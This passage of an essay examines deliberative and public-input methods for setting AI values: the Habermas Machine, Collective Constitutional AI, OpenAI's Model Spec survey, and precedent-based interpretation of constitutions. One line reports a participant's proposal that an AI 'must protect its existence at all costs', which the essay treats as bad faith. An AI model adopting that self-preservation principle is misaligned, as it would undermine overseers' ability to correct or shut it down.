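In groups that began with both supporters and opponents, fewer people strongly agreed with more ambiguous statements, and more gave lukewarm or neutral responses. The share who disagreed hardly changed, so vagueness seems to have reduced enthusiasm without winning over opponents. Dong and colleagues also looked at four public consultations in Taiwan and Austria, and found no consistent sign that vaguer proposals appealed to both sides.

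A language model did the rating in these analyses. Its scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with those of real people on a set of university speech policies, and the researchers did not check it against people on the British statements. The result is still some evidence against the sceptic, and it is encouraging for anyone who wants the public to agree on something definite.

### Endorsement and Habermas's standard

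Habermas wanted people to agree because of the reasons they had heard, with nobody afraid to object. A high approval rating doesn't show that they agreed in this way. But parts of the procedure suit his standard well. Members write in private, so a mill worker could mention the dismissals without her foreman finding out, as long as the mill's owner didn't run the system. Nobody can dominate by talking longest, and every ranking counts equally.

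The members never answer one another. They write twice and evaluate statements twice, always alone, as Palomo Hernández points out in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*. Habermas's later theory requires people to defend their claims to whoever challenges them, but here the challenges go to a model. The model rewrites the text to raise its predicted approval, and it cannot answer for the text as a partner in discourse would. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* likewise argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation.

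Palomo Hernández also thinks that the designers misread Habermas, who in 2022 called consensus "unattainable". In this reading, people must be open to agreement to argue at all, but they need not reach it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the same objection from another critic, Volpe. This is a fair objection to the machine's name, but Palomo Hernández goes too far in writing that the design rules out ending in open disagreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay about the system, explains that common ground can consist of propositions people accept for the sake of a conversation without deeply believing them. A statement may say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and people who endorse it have agreed only on how to describe their disagreement.

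The choice of question is a more serious problem. A language model generated candidate questions from examples that the researchers supplied, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. One example asked whether it would be good to "further increase" taxes on corporations. Palomo Hernández observes that "further" can suggest those taxes have already gone up a lot. A group in the mill town could deliberate carefully about whether to raise the minimum wage without asking why the mill pays what it does or why the town has one newspaper. Palomo Hernández accepts that participants could choose the questions themselves. That seems an easy improvement, but people who had stopped talking about wages might not choose a question about them.

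The later essay also quotes Habermas's demand that "no one capable of making a relevant contribution has been excluded". The citizens' assembly became more favourable to asylum seekers, but people still abroad who hoped to apply for asylum could not take part. An assembly in the mill town would likewise leave out the strikers who moved away.

Larger groups would solve only part of this. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes a hypothetical process in which 1,000 residents are divided among 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, combine the statements in groups of ten, and then combine the results. The residents could inspect the text at each stage. But suppose 100 of them blame the owner, one at each table. Each table's statement may give that view half a sentence or omit it. The next stage works from those statements, so it could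 easily miss that one resident in ten held the same view.

Another obstacle is time. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This might bring in a woman who works full time and has children to feed. But if only her representative heard the objections, she would have no reason to change her mind, and she might struggle to tell whether the representative had changed its position for a reason she would accept.

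### Principles from a thousand Americans

The Habermas Machine produces a statement that people can read and reject. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used public input to train a chatbot. They adapted Constitutional AI, a method in which a developer writes a list of principles called a constitution. A model criticises and revises its own answers using a principle drawn at random from the list. It then judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and learns from these judgements.

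About 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements about how an AI should behave and cast more than 38,000 votes on them, according to He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. Polis, the platform they used, groups people who vote alike, and the organisers kept statements that had enough support across the groups. Four of the researchers then merged similar statements by hand and rewrote them as principles, in the form of instructions to choose whichever response better fitted a description, according to Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

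The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with the one Anthropic had written. It put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness, and their answers to political survey questions leaned in similar directions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in nine categories, such as age and religion. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused. The differences were modest, and nobody could trace them to particular principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not investigated how closely a model trained in this way follows any specific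 principle in its constitution.

The requirement of broad support also removed statements that divided the groups, such as one that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and another that it should prioritise personal responsibility and individual liberty over collective welfare. The participants agreed that an AI should be balanced, but they did not agree on which considerations it should weigh. These two statements are close to the assumptions that separate two of the explanations of the woman's poverty, so a model trained on either would have had some guidance about which explanation to emphasise.

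A process open to everyone also attracts people who don't take it seriously. One participant proposed that the AI "must protect its existence at all costs". He et al. warn that organisers need a way to tell bad-faith proposals from sincere minority views. Voting cannot separate the two, because both get few votes.

### OpenAI's survey of model answers

In August 2025, OpenAI published a survey that asked people to judge answers instead of principles. More than 1,000 people in several countries ranked alternative replies to value-laden requests and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour. It reported that people mostly agreed with the Spec, and it changed some passages where they did not.

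Judging answers has an advantage over voting on principles, because people can see what they are approving. Someone who favours "balance" might dislike every balanced answer she reads. But OpenAI chose the requests and decided which changes to make. The comparison also depended on how one model interpreted the Spec. If another model had interpreted a passage differently, OpenAI would have found different disagreements with the public.

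### Gadamer's objection to principles

Gadamer held that people work out what a rule means partly by applying it, so nobody understands it completely beforehand. For example, a town that bans vehicles from its park hasn't yet decided whether the ban covers wheelchairs or a child's bicycle. Whoever decides will draw on ideas about the purpose of parks that aren't in the rule.

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, makes this argument about AI. It runs roughly as follows.

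1. A general principle leaves open which features of a case matter and how much weight the principle has against others.
2. Someone therefore has to make a further judgement. It may be a rater, a model acting as a rater, or the person who writes the raters' instructions.
3. Whoever makes it starts from an interpretive horizon that the list of principles doesn't contain.
4. The training data usually records only which of two answers won, so nobody can recover the judgement from it later.
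5. A company can therefore publish one set of principles and, without intending to, train its model on another.

Razeghi bases this on existing evidence from *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), a study that Buyl also led. It sorts pairs of answers into three classes: consensus, where at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other; conflict, where principles favour different answers; and indifference, where no principle favours either. According to Razeghi, conflict and indifference made up a large part of the preference data the study examined, and raters sometimes chose against the principles even where there was a consensus.

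Suppose a rater compares two replies to the woman, one that kindly tells her to retrain as a welder and one that explains that her rent is high for her wage. A principle of giving practical help favours the first, while a principle of making few assumptions about the user favours the second. If the company's only principles were to be polite and truthful, and both replies were, the principles would give no reason to prefer either. In both cases, the rater's own view of poverty may determine which reply the rater chooses.

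*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* also notes that a developer can reduce conflict by removing controversial principles, but that this may increase indifference. This is a serious problem for public constitutions, because keeping only the principles both sides support removes the ones that would have determined which frame to use, and leaves that choice to whoever interprets the rest.

### How much interpreters disagree

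The objection would matter little if all competent readers applied a principle the same way. A study by He and colleagues tested this with five openly downloadable models and 56 rules adapted from an earlier constitution for Claude. Each model judged whether the answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, one on recognising a right to equality and the other on desiring only humanity's benefit, there was disagreement in more than 85% of conversations.

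These figures sound worse than they are, because a case counts as a disagreement even if only one of the five models differs. If each model independently gave the usual verdict 85% of the time, all five would agree in only about 44% of cases. The two worst rules show much deeper disagreement, since each model would have to depart from the usual verdict about a third of the time to produce their figures. Some of this disagreement is probably about whether a rule applies at all. For example, a reply that corrects a spreadsheet formula doesn't recognise or deny a right to equality.

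*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) compared methods of applying a constitution. In one, a language model read the principles and chose between two answers. In others, each principle had a vote and a fixed rule, such as majority, combined the votes. Dong and colleagues report that the methods agreed on only 73% of choices. Because every choice had two options, methods that picked at random would have agreed on half.

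So a constitution does constrain its interpreters, but it leaves them a good deal of room. Nor can a developer see how a model uses that room by showing it ready-made pairs of answers. Razeghi points out that a model in use writes its own answers, and may ask a question or refuse where the test offered neither option. The difference this can make has a limit,

|*R*<sub>own</sub> − *R*<sub>test</sub>| ≤ 2*L* × TV(*P*, *Q*),

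where *R*<sub>own</sub> is the average fault in the answers that the model writes, *R*<sub>test</sub> is the average fault in the test's answers, *L* is the highest possible fault score, and TV(*P*, *Q*) is the total variation distance between the two distributions of requests and answers.

Suppose an answer scores 1 if it explains poverty only by the user's choices, and 0 otherwise. If 10% of the test's answers do this and 40% of the model's own answers do, the test understates the fault by 0.3. The formula doesn't give the size of the gap for any real model. It is also looser than necessary, since for scores between 0 and *L* the gap can't exceed *L* × TV(*P*, *Q*). But it gives a good reason to examine what a model writes without being given options.

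### One principle and two answers

Anthropic asks Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to "offer balanced information on genuinely contested questions", use neutral terms instead of loaded ones, and avoid false balance where the evidence is clear. Suppose the woman asks Claude why she is poor when she works full time.

Claude might treat a question as contested if many people disagree about it. People disagree about why full-time workers are poor, so Claude would describe explanations based on personal choices, low wages, housing costs and perhaps religion, each as its supporters would. This would respect the different views of the people Claude serves and avoid telling the person asking which politics to adopt.

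Or Claude might treat a question as contested only if informed people still disagree after looking at the evidence. Nobody disputes that rent takes half her pay before tax, so Claude would tell her plainly that her wage is low for what housing costs in her town. It would offer balanced views only on what she might do about it. This would avoid the false balance of suggesting that she might be lazy when she has just said she works 40 hours a week.

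Both answers follow the principle, and a fair-minded reader could defend either, but they frame her poverty differently. The longer list includes her choices as a possible cause, whether or not anything she said points to them. The plainer answer attributes her poverty to wages and rent, and drops God's will without discussion. A critic on the right could object that it doesn't address why she has this job and not a better one. Asking for neutral terms doesn't resolve this either, because "low-paid" draws attention to the employer and "low-skilled" to the worker, and a writer who avoids both will have trouble describing her job.

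Company tests that pair opposite political requests would probably miss the difference, since her question has no obvious opposite. Under the constitution, Claude should resolve unclear passages by choosing the reading that makes the document "the most coherent version of itself", taking account of the text, Anthropic's explanations and Anthropic's views on particular cases. That would rule out many bad readings, but it doesn't clearly rule out either of these two, because the passage about balance supports one and the warning about false balance supports the other.

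### Publicly decided cases

Courts have long had to apply general rules to cases that the rules' writers never imagined. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) argues that AI developers can learn from how courts do this. A judge begins with the rule, then looks at how earlier judges applied it. Their decisions show what the rule means in practice and limit what she can reasonably decide. She gives reasons for her decision, which then guides later judges. Caputo suggests that developers combine principles and cases in a similar way when they train models.

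Suppose a public panel has already decided two cases about Claude's principle of balance. When a nurse asked why he couldn't afford a flat, the panel approved an answer that compared his salary with local rents before suggesting anything he might do. When a well-paid lawyer asked why he was always in debt, it approved one that began with his spending. After these decisions, it would be hard to defend an answer that told the woman to try harder without looking at her rent, so the principle has become more definite even though its wording is the same.

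People may also find it easier to agree on cases than on principles. Caputo draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who uses the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for a decision that people accept for different reasons. A union organiser might approve of the nurse's answer because it exposes low pay, and a landlord because it might persuade the town to allow more building, even though the two would not have agreed on a general principle about poverty. OpenAI's survey collected judgements of this kind, but a ranking becomes a useful precedent only when later interpreters can see the reasons for it and must take account of them.

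He et al. offer indirect evidence that guidance can make interpreters more consistent. They took the five rules on which their models disagreed most and told the models to follow one of twelve reading strategies adapted from law, such as reading a rule narrowly or by its purpose. The models usually disagreed less than they did without such an instruction, but the benefit depended on the rule. Only a few strategies helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. They did not test precedents, and they measured agreement rather than correctness, so five models given the same instruction could agree and all be wrong.

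Gadamer would probably have welcomed Caputo's proposal, since he took the judge as an example of how all interpretation works. A body of decided cases is a tradition, which each new decision continues and slightly alters. But it therefore also has the problem Habermas saw in traditions. If the mill town's residents had sat on the panel, they might have approved an answer telling the nurse to work more shifts, and later models would have followed it. A panel of psychiatrists in 1965 would have set a precedent for telling gay men that they were ill.

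Precedents also leave some choices to the interpreter. The woman resembles the nurse because rent takes so much of her pay. If she adds that she has turned down two better jobs, she begins to resemble the lawyer, whose own decisions were part of the problem. Which resemblance matters more depends on what the interpreter thinks poverty is, and the earlier cases don't settle that. Caputo accepts that precedents sometimes support several decisions equally well, and that a judge must then turn to considerations such as justice or policy. At that point the interpreter's own assumptions affect the decision again.

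A judge who does this has to explain her reasoning in public, and the losing side can usually appeal. The woman gets a single answer in a private conversation. Even if Claude had followed a published case, she would not know which one unless it told her, and she could not ask a higher court whether her case was like the nurse's. A company could have the model name the case it relied on and let users send disputed answers to the panel. But with more than a billion people asking questions, the panel could hear very few disputes, and someone would have to choose which ones.
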